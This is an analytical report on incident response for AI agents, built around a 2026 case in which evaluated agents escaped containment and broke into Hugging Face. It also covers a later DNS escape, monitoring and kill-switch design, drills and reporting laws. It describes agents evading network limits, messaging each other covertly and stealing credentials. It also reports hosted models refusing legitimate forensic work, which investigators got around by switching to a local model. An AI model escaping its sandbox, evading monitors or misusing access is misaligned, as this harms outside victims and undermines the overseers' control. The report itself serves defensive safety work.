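By mid-October 2026, a page that OpenAI set up after the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face listed 19 cases of OpenAI agents misbehaving. Most of the cases dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Six cases that it published in September all came from training or testing (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*), so the list is a poor guide to how often released products fail. OpenAI said that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

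Independent collections of incidents depend on the same disclosures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws mostly on public reports. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, warns that companies may have had much more severe incidents that they didn't report or didn't catch.

These gaps could bias the comparison between runbooks and improvisation in either direction. A company is unlikely to publish a long account of a fault that an on-call responder fixed in ten minutes by following a runbook, so the public record probably makes runbooks look less useful than they are. Companies may also keep quiet about improvised fixes that made things worse. Developers could settle much of this from their own alert logs by recording, for every incident in a year, whether a runbook existed, whether responders had to depart from it, and whether the repair lasted.

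## The response to the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under internal evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The evaluation measured how well models could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses for its products. A research model never intended for release did most of the damage. OpenAI also released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public.

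The breach came from an internal test, not a released product. No customers depended on the test, so OpenAI could have stopped it at any moment, and doing so would only have delayed some research.

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report gives the times of the main events, so outsiders can compare what responders knew with what they decided.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
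| June 27 | Suspicious activity in the research network came from the evaluation | Let the run continue |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | Shut down the service and revoke the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | The rebuilt service was running, with the known flaws blocked | Resume the evaluations |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in | Ask whether it affected OpenAI's data |
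| July 19 | Someone or something was using internal credentials in an unusual way | Stop the evaluation |
| July 20 | The agents had stored Hugging Face credentials | Tell Hugging Face, block the evaluation and restrict network access |
| July 25 | The research model had driven the break-in | Halt all training and use of that model |

OpenAI reports no decisions about the agents between July 7 and July 17. The whole break-in took place in those ten days.

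### The decisions before the break-in

A security monitoring tool raised the alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and found that the agents were exchanging messages through an internal service, which they weren't supposed to do. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI hasn't explained the team's reasoning. The evaluation asked agents to attack software, so the team may have taken signs of an attack as a normal part of the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another team had seen the messages a month earlier, along with agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.

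Late on July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the service offline, saved its contents as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker.

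The responders repaired the broken-into server quickly and competently. The repair seemed to work at first, since three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. But the responders had closed one route without dealing with the agents' habit of looking for routes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the July 5 response didn't know about the agents' messages or understand their importance. Rebuilding the service erased the messages as a side effect.

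OpenAI resumed the evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the internet again by a different method, so the repair had lasted less than two days. Waymo's repair for freeway construction zones also didn't last.

Responders could have treated the restart as a test of the repair, for example by running a few agents for two days while someone checked every outgoing connection, and expanding the evaluation only if none got out. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes the security expert Jake Williams, who argues that OpenAI's security team knew the agents were exploiting this service and still didn't add monitoring to catch further attempts, which he calls "nothing short of negligence". He was judging with hindsight, but the July 5 responders already knew which service the agents had attacked.

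### Seventy-six hours in which nobody responded

The agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's internal data came at 04:38 on July 11, about 76 hours later.

Under the time inequality, that was plenty of time for containment. OpenAI's responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after they received the alert on July 19. At that speed, they could have learned of the renewed internet access 70 hours after it began and still begun stopping the runs before Hugging Face lost any data. They already knew how to stop an evaluation, so they wouldn't have needed to invent anything.

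The Apollo 13 engineers didn't have much longer than the 76 hours at OpenAI, but they could use nearly all of their time because they noticed the failure almost at once. Nobody at OpenAI was working on the problem during those 76 hours. Eleven and a half days passed between the renewed access and the alert that finally led staff to stop the runs.

OpenAI had less time to protect another victim, a customer of the cloud computing company Modal. Agents had run their own commands in the customer's system by 08:30 on July 9, so OpenAI would have had to act within about 32 hours to protect every outsider. That was still several times longer than its responders later needed.

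### How OpenAI discovered its part in the breach

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into its network. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its data. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention anyone checking at that stage whether the system might be its own.

The alert on July 19 arrived at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A delay of a few hours can therefore do harm even when people are already investigating.

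In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because its attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

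OpenAI made this discovery on the day it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials. Sharing evidence with the right people helped more than any technical procedure, since neither company could have found the connection so quickly from its own logs. After the Medicare breach, by contrast, OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went unread for almost 36 hours.

OpenAI then blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere and initially cut off all outgoing network access from the affected research environment. It publicly acknowledged its role on July 21. By July 23, staff had reported that every run using the research model's family was shut down. On July 25, OpenAI halted all training and use of the model and others derived from it. But on July 29, staff found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut it down.

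The six days between the alert and the full halt were less dangerous than the earlier delay, because the network restrictions were already in place. The forgotten version shows that responders need an up-to-date list of where a model's copies are to reliably follow a runbook's instruction to stop them all.

### Hugging Face's investigation

Hugging Face had less time to respond than OpenAI. Over a weekend, the agents gained extensive control over several groups of machines less than 13 hours after one of them first ran a command on a Hugging Face server.

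Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. However, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several monitoring tools had produced warnings during the attack and that the company had given those warnings too low a priority. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agents' network access on July 13. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

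Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the logs to leading AI models hosted by other companies. The logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

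Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. They ran it on their own machines and used it to reconstruct the order of events, identify stolen credentials and separate real damage from false leads. The company estimated that this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the credentials inside the company.

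According to noze, the model also helped staff decode disguised data in the logs. A simple search had found only a quarter of the secrets they eventually recovered. A response based on that search could have left many stolen credentials in use.

In Kendra and Wachtendorf's terms, this was mostly reproductive improvisation, because staff restored a capacity they had expected to have. It also supports Weick's idea that people improvise best with familiar materials. Hugging Face's business is hosting downloadable models, so its staff knew which models were available and had machines to run them on. A hospital facing the same refusal might have needed days just to find suitable hardware.

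The team also had to decide how much of its infrastructure to trust. Rob Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that the company rebuilt roughly a third of it from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of code from their test that looked exactly like malicious software, and staff couldn't tell which pieces were dangerous. Rebuilding let them restore service without having to identify every dangerous piece first.

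### How a workaround became written advice

Because of the refusals, Hugging Face's first public statement advised other defenders to choose and check, before an incident, a capable model that they can run themselves. The company added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Twelve days later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, published guidance on the breach that drew on the experience of more than 50 security leaders. Lee, a co-author, says the team that handled the incident reviewed the guidance. It includes the same preparation and sets out tasks for an organisation's first week, month and quarter. It also recommends giving every AI agent a named human owner and approving in advance the authority to shut agents down.

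Some AI providers let approved security staff apply for exceptions to their safety filters, but Lee thinks defenders should have a tested model as their fallback instead of depending on this process. Applying for an exception during an attack could use up time that responders need. noze similarly recommends that the response plan name the substitute model and that staff test it in advance.

A developer could turn this advice into a short runbook entry. The following version is invented:

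1. If a hosted model refuses to analyse attack data twice, stop rewording the request and switch to the local model.
2. Start the stored copy on machines with no internet connection. Either of the two security leads may do this without further approval.
3. Give the model a log from an old incident, with known answers. If it misses an important event, call the person responsible for maintaining it.
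4. Load the new log. Check every finding against the original records before acting on it.

Staff would repeat the first three steps every three months and record how long they took. They would also need to protect the local model, since an intruder could misuse it.

During the breach, Hugging Face's staff had to discover the refusals, think of an alternative and set it up. With this entry, an on-call responder who had never seen the problem could have the alternative working in minutes. The improvisation has become a routine step, which frees people to work on new problems, as Wachtendorf and Kendra would expect.

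However, the entry covers only this obstacle. The next team may find that its local model can't read a new type of log, or that the attack has disabled the machines the model runs on. In either case, someone will again have to find a substitute that nobody has listed.

### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI announced its changes on August 26, 2026. Several were still in development at that point.

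| Change | Status in late August | Earlier problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers, graded by severity, for behaviour such as evading limits or unauthorised communication between agents | In development | Letting the run continue on June 27 |
| Rules on which teams respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | In development | Restarting on July 7 without knowing about the agents' messages |
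| A page to staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, and a pause unless they can rule the alert false within 30 minutes | In use | The wait of five and a half hours on July 19 |
| An automatic stop if nobody answers the page | In development | Alerts that arrive at night or on a weekend |
| A tool that stops all evaluations of a given type at once | In development | Stopping separate runs one by one |

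On June 27, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they are expected to pause a run unless they can show that the alert is false, so an engineer who is unsure no longer has to persuade anyone that something is wrong.

Pausing 30 minutes after the alert, as the rule requires, could have made a difference on July 19, because the agents read the stored secrets about two hours and forty minutes after it. But the alert concerned unusual credential use, and staff connected it to the evaluation only later. Until staff know which run is responsible, they can be sure of stopping it only by pausing every run that might be. OpenAI was developing a tool to stop all evaluations of a given type, which would make this easier.

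A rule like this also reduces running time. Suppose a developer receives 20 severe alerts a week and its staff rule out 16 of them within half an hour. If each of the other four leads to a three-hour pause, the developer loses 12 hours of running time. An internal evaluation can tolerate that. A public chatbot unavailable for 12 hours a week would lose users, some of whom might depend on it. For a released product, a developer might therefore limit usage or remove the agent's tools after 30 minutes instead of shutting everything down.

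The rules on who can approve a restart may be as important as the rules on when to shut a service down. The July 5 responders shut down the compromised service, so a better stopping rule alone wouldn't have prevented the mistake of July 7. Two groups at OpenAI already knew about the messages, so a useful restart rule would require the person approving the restart to ask every team that had investigated the agents what it had seen.

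### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have detected the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitoring uses AI to read a model's written reasoning and check its actions for signs of cheating, evasion or other misconduct. At the time, OpenAI had such monitors on much of its other work, but not on these evaluations.

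If the estimate is right, responders would have had at least 24 hours to carry out a stop. On July 19, it took less than six hours to begin one. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, so a monitor would plausibly have noticed.

The estimate should be treated with caution, though. OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour, so testing them on the same incident may overstate how well they would detect a new one. The estimate also doesn't include a rate of false alarms, and staff who receive too many may start to dismiss real ones. "More than a day" is also too imprecise to establish whether the page would have come before the agents broke into the Modal customer's system, which happened almost two days before the first disclosure from Hugging Face.

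Above all, an alert is only useful if people act on it. The June 27 alert reached the right staff, who investigated, found the right evaluation, and let it continue. Without the new rule about pausing, an earlier alarm in July might have met the same response.

### What outsiders could and couldn't investigate

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as July 7 to 13. That excludes the decisions of June 27 and July 5, and the alert and containment that began on July 19. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of its response.

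That account is not entirely consistent. OpenAI says in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in its technical report, published the same day, it says only that they "could have". It therefore admits a mistake only in the blog post.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also criticises the omission of the researchers' instructions to the agents. Jessica Hebenstreit, another expert whom IANS quotes, says OpenAI told defenders to learn from the incident but didn't tell them what to do. IANS suggests defining in advance when unexpected agent behaviour counts as an incident and what steps responders should take to isolate the agent and investigate.

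METR wants AI companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An investigator who could interview the staff on call on June 27 might learn whether they lacked a rule, lacked authority or saw nothing alarming.

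### A missing trigger or a failure of recognition

On one reading, OpenAI needed a better runbook. It had designed the test environment to keep agents off the internet, so it had plainly considered that one might get out. A rule could have required staff to stop the run whenever an agent reached the internet, whatever the reason. Responders wouldn't have needed to understand the agents' messages or predict that Hugging Face would be the target. As with the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, they could have contained the problem first and diagnosed it afterwards. A team had seen forbidden internet access in late May, six weeks before the break-in.

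The other reading is that OpenAI's staff had the evidence but didn't recognise what kind of event it was. Agents in separate runs were supposed to work alone, but they had begun to share discoveries and help one another. The July 5 responders saw a compromised server and repaired it as security staff normally would. OpenAI says novel agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and several kinds of specialist may need to look at it. A list of triggers would have helped little if nobody had thought to include this behaviour. Even a broad trigger such as "suspicious network activity" might have been useless, since an evaluation of hacking skills constantly produces such activity.

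The missing trigger explains the decisions made in the weeks before July 5 fairly well, because crossing a network boundary is easy to define and OpenAI had already forbidden it. The failure of recognition better explains the restart on July 7. By then responders had stopped the harmful activity and had time to think, but they treated the agents' behaviour as a flaw in one service. A rule could have made them wait longer before restarting, but someone would still have had to realise that the agents would look for another way out.

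The two failures also made each other worse. A mandatory stop in June would have given specialists who might have recognised the danger a reason to examine the agents' messages before anything went wrong. OpenAI had considerable capacity to improvise, but it brought in teams from across the company, outside experts and its executives only on July 20, a week after the agents had left Hugging Face's systems.

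## What developers' plans, laws and drills now require

OpenAI had to use its new response rules within a month of announcing them. On September 20, 2026, one of its agents was supposed to complete a training task by searching a stored copy of the web, without access to the live internet. But it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which converts website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot.

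### The September pause

OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In July, detection had taken eleven and a half days. The time needed to stop the run fell much less, from five and a half hours to two and a half.

If the September alert was among the most severe, staff missed the new 30-minute limit for pausing a run by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed, which would explain much of the delay. A company can find such a fault only by trying to stop a real run, preferably one it can do without, because the written rule doesn't show whether the switch works.

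After stopping the affected run, OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It explained why in a statement quoted in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS (not the security firm of the same name that criticised the July response). OpenAI's safety case, its evidence-based argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it.

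The pause lasted until October 1. Engineers added blocks at two independent layers, so one could fail without letting an agent out. After the failed restart in July, OpenAI said this time it would stay paused until it had confirmed the repair and testers had attacked the system.

OpenAI's pause in training its latest models was the second time in three months that it had paused development, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August the company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned run on hold.

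### A faster way to stop a model

OpenAI has since described Control Room, the system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), when a monitor flags a job to be stopped, it sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the servers running the model check whether the job still has permission and refuse the request if it doesn't. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking every request afresh.

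Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, because the check takes place on the servers. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from frontier research jobs until it is working again. That default is sensible for research, but in a hospital's chatbot it would turn a fault in the safety system into an outage. OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public services.

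The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system gives the order. If monitoring takes 15 minutes to notice a problem and staff use the full half-hour to assess the alert, the agent has about 46 minutes before it is stopped. OpenAI has removed the assessment step for the clearest case, and a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. If detection took as long as it did in September, a similar escape would last about 16 minutes.

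OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes another precaution, in which the company had its strongest models attack its own research environment. The models looked for ways out of virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers), for new routes to the internet, and for ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, as the July agents had done.

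Such tests can uncover routes that no runbook writer thought of, and OpenAI continues to run them. But they test the barriers rather than the staff, so if a test agent escapes, engineers learn where the barriers failed but not whether the on-call responder would have stopped a real run.

### Drills in developers' safety policies

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, also recommended safety drills for staff at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies. Staff would mainly have practised default responses to foreseeable scenarios, including how to withstand pressure from the company's business interests. The April 2025 revision appears to have dropped the drills.

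On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with Californian and European rules. OpenAI still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its Preparedness Framework. The Frontier Governance Framework describes an internal AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for deciding whether an event is an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then contain the incident and look for its root cause. Afterwards, the company "may" conduct a retrospective "if needed".

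The document doesn't mention drills or identify who can withdraw a released model. OpenAI may cover both in the separate response plan, and it may hold drills without announcing them. It has publicly committed to written procedures and response teams, but not to drills.

Later in 2026, OpenAI did more to help staff report problems. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new internal process for raising safety issues. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company investigates failed safeguards even if they caused no harm, and any employee can propose an incident for public disclosure. These measures might have helped the team that saw forbidden internet access in May warn the people who later restarted the evaluations.

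Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closer to promising both procedures and practice. Tech Policy Press (2024) quotes the policy's commitment to develop "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". The scenarios were a pause in training after a model reached a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving the model's weights (the file of numbers set by training), and severe jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Anthropic also promised exercises to make sure it was ready for them. It has since revised the policy, so its current commitments may differ.

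Google DeepMind's framework centres on alerts that a model is approaching a "critical capability level". Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, counts these alerts among the clear internal triggers that leading developers have adopted. An alert that a model may soon be able to help build a weapon gives staff time to strengthen safeguards before release, but a released chatbot that starts giving dangerous advice overnight needs a different kind of response. In 2024, Tech Policy Press found no clear, detailed plan for such incidents in the policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI.

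METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies. The shared elements include conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and ways of holding the company to its policy, but not rehearsing a response to an incident.

### Reporting deadlines

Laws on advanced AI models regulate incident reporting in more detail than incident response. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and those that sign a voluntary code of practice accept specific deadlines.

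| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of the model's involvement |
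| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories of the EU code must also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. None of these provisions sets a deadline for containing the incident or requires a drill.

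California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises such a risk. ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's stray Thai characters would not count.

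Every deadline in the table depends on the developer knowing about the incident. The Medicare breach caused no reported injuries, so California's definition probably doesn't cover it, but it is a useful test of the 15-day limit. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, 2026, so a 15-day limit would have expired on August 27, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. OpenAI would not have missed any deadline during the 54 days before August 12.

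SB 53 may discourage developers from promising drills. A large developer must follow its own published framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company that promises four drills a year and holds three therefore takes a legal risk that vaguer wording would avoid. This might be one reason OpenAI uses phrases such as "if needed", although it hasn't said so. Lawmakers could remove the incentive by requiring every large developer to hold drills.

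Reporting duties also add work during an incident, so a developer would do well to assign them to someone who isn't trying to fix the system.

### Proposals for doing both

Outside researchers tend to recommend both written procedures and the ability to depart from them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where O'Brien and colleagues developed their toolbox of restrictions, proposes a four-stage process in which staff prepare, monitor, carry out a response, and then recover and learn from the event. Tech Policy Press summarises the third stage as carrying out the playbook and adjusting it as events develop. The toolbox gives responders options for adjusting the playbook, but the summary doesn't cover how they would learn to adjust it well.

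Somani, Friedman and colleagues recommend practice more directly in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report for the research organisation RAND. It covers emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI system. They found no clear thresholds for when to start an emergency response. They want developers to write escalation protocols, test them in regular training exercises, and prepare rapid, flexible containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if the system has already gained control of significant resources by the time someone notices. There would then be little time for either a runbook or improvisation to help.

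Mengesha argues that developers' safety policies implicitly assume that prevention will work. Even a developer that prevents 99% of 300 potentially serious failures a year would still have three. The companies and agencies involved may then be discussing the response with one another for the first time.

Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses to imagined scenarios. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company might post a bond, which it would lose if its stated trigger occurred and it didn't act. The scenarios would be revised using lessons from drills and real incidents.

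Such a registry could have revealed that San Francisco's dispatchers depended on a Waymo hotline that would slow down in the same emergency as the cars. It would help less with an event nobody had imagined, since the filings are essentially runbooks for listed scenarios. Mengesha partly addresses this by asking organisations to disclose how they reach decisions as well as what triggers them. Other responders could then predict how a company would behave in an unlisted situation.

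Chatham House, a British policy institute, warns that in an international crisis "complete improvisation is likely to be too protracted". It recommends that governments draft agreements in advance, in separate parts that officials can combine to suit the crisis. It also wants emergency powers with preset triggers and judicial limits, and teams of technical experts from allied countries to help diagnose and contain an incident.

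Its precedent for a ready-made agreement is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A draft existed years before governments agreed on the amendment. The draft probably saved time, but the negotiators didn't face a deadline of hours or days. The precedent is better evidence that governments can prepare an agreement early than that they could activate one in an emergency.

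*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum essay, emphasises that every Apollo mission had written abort procedures for each phase, and recommends similarly planned responses for each way a model might subvert its own evaluation. That makes sense for failures that developers can list, but Apollo 13's controllers also had to recognise that the emergency return procedure on board no longer applied.

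### AI incident exercises so far

In June 2024 CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours discussing how they would share information and work together after a simulated attack on a system that used AI. A second exercise that year involved about 150 people. CISA used both exercises to develop a playbook, published in January 2025, for sharing information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them.

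Practice in the CISA exercises improved the written procedure. Google's tests also helped, by exposing a conference line that was too small. But the CISA exercises were about cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence about how a developer would handle a model that flatters users or misreads laboratory results. A tabletop discussion also can't reveal that a switch is broken or that a rollback takes a day.

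Chatham House has held scenario exercises for policymakers and reports that they pushed participants to consider the wider consequences of their options for governing AI. That is a reasonable aim for people who will negotiate or issue orders, but a much weaker result than a measured improvement in how fast or how well people respond.

Developers could provide better evidence by publishing the results of their drills. A short account would be enough for others to learn from if it described the planted fault, how many people took part, how long they took to contain the fault and any harm their repair caused. Developers could leave out details that would help an attacker.

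### The parts of a capacity to improvise

To go beyond runbooks, a developer would first need a test replica. For a chatbot, this means a copy of the model with its system prompt, filters and tools, plus simulated users who behave roughly like real ones. An agent's replica would also need imitation websites, bank accounts or databases for the agent to act on. Staff should be able to start the replica within minutes and load an earlier version for comparison.

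Before using the replica in a drill, staff should also block its connections to real systems and check that the blocks work. The agent that escaped in September and the model that submitted real visa applications were both supposed to be working with imitations.

Second, developers need people who can leave their routine duties, as NASA's White Team did. An AI developer could keep a small reserve of engineers whose ordinary projects can wait, and train others to replace them at night. It would also need quick access to people outside engineering. If a chatbot misreads laboratory results, for example, a doctor can tell the team which errors are likely to kill someone, which the engineers may not know.

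Someone on duty must also have the authority to stop the system. The forum essay on Apollo argues that this authority should be "structural, not advisory", meaning that executives can't treat the decision as a suggestion. For a released product, the person on duty may need several ways to restrict the system without shutting it down completely.

Finally, staff need to practise on scenarios they haven't seen. The Dutch pilot experiment suggests that drills should vary widely, and that practice with filters may not prepare people for a runaway agent. In the following invented drill, the chatbot misreads laboratory results and only the organisers know why.

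| Time | What the organisers do | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Start simulated conversations on the replica, with the fault in 1% of medical answers | Whether monitoring detects it |
| 10:00 | Send in three user complaints if nobody has noticed | Whether staff recognise an incident |
| 11:00 | Make the head of the model team unavailable | Whether anyone else can make decisions |
| 12:00 | Disable the usual tool for changing filters | Whether the backup controls work |
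| 14:00 | Run 10,000 new conversations through the proposed repair | Whether it works and what else it breaks |

The organisers should include some questions about emergencies in the last step. A repair that blocks every message containing a laboratory result would pass a simple test for misread units, but it would also stop the chatbot from telling someone with a dangerous potassium level to go to hospital.

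### What it would cost

No good public figures exist for the cost of maintaining this capacity at an AI developer, but an invented example gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a company holds four one-day drills a year, each with 12 participants and three organisers who spend five days preparing it. It also keeps three engineers in reserve, who lose 30% of their productive time because they can only take on work they can drop at short notice. A full-time employee works 220 days a year.

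| Item | Calculation | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 4 × 12 × 1 | 48 |
| Organisers | 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 |
| Reserve engineers | 3 × 220 × 0.3 | 198 |
| **Total** | | **306** |

The total comes to about 1.4 full-time employees. A large developer could easily afford that, but a company with ten engineers might not be able to. The reserve accounts for almost two thirds of the cost, so a small company could save most of the money by sharing a reserve with others or paying outside experts to be available. Those experts would know less about its system, which matters if Weick is right about familiar materials.

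Computing power is an additional expense. The replica only needs to run during drills, tests and incidents, but monitoring has to run all the time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring for its riskiest work adds about 20% to that work's computing cost. If the computing costs $10 million a month, monitoring adds another $2 million. Monitoring is likely to cost much more than the drills, but it helps developers notice failures sooner, and slow detection caused the longest delays in several of the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

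### Objections to regular drills

If drills always take place on the first Tuesday of the quarter and end with a rollback, staff will learn only that routine. Mengesha warns that monitoring systems can similarly decay into periodic check-ins without continued investment. Organisers can vary the timing and causes of the simulated incidents, ask outsiders to write some of the scenarios, and make the next drill harder when everyone succeeds. They should also follow up results that seem far-fetched, as Hannigan's team at NASA did after the simulated loss of the fuel cells.

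Unannounced drills carry their own risk, since staff may mistake a real alert for an exercise. Organisers could tell staff that a drill is under way but keep the cause of the simulated incident secret. They would learn less about how people react to surprise, but that trade-off is probably worthwhile for a developer still building trust in its alerts.

A more serious objection is that the people best able to run drills are often those best able to prevent incidents, so designing an exercise takes time from work on safer training or stronger filters. Mengesha accepts that prevention should still come first for the gravest risks, but argues that additional effort may now do more good in response work because it has been neglected. Nobody has measured whether this is true for AI developers. Drills can also help with prevention by revealing a missing alert or a broken control that engineers can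 fix before an incident.

Stopping systems more readily will produce false alarms, which can erode confidence in the rules and create pressure to relax them. Competition adds to that pressure, because a company that pauses bears the cost while its rivals and the public share the benefits of avoiding a major accident. Mengesha expects companies to underinvest for this reason. A common legal requirement would reduce the disadvantage, although a badly written one could produce drills that satisfy an inspector but teach staff little.

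Managers might also use the freedom to improvise as an excuse to keep a dangerous product running. A developer can guard against this by making it easier to stop a system than to restart it. The on-call responder could act alone to restrict the product, but lifting the restriction would require a successful test on the replica and the agreement of someone who hadn't designed the repair.
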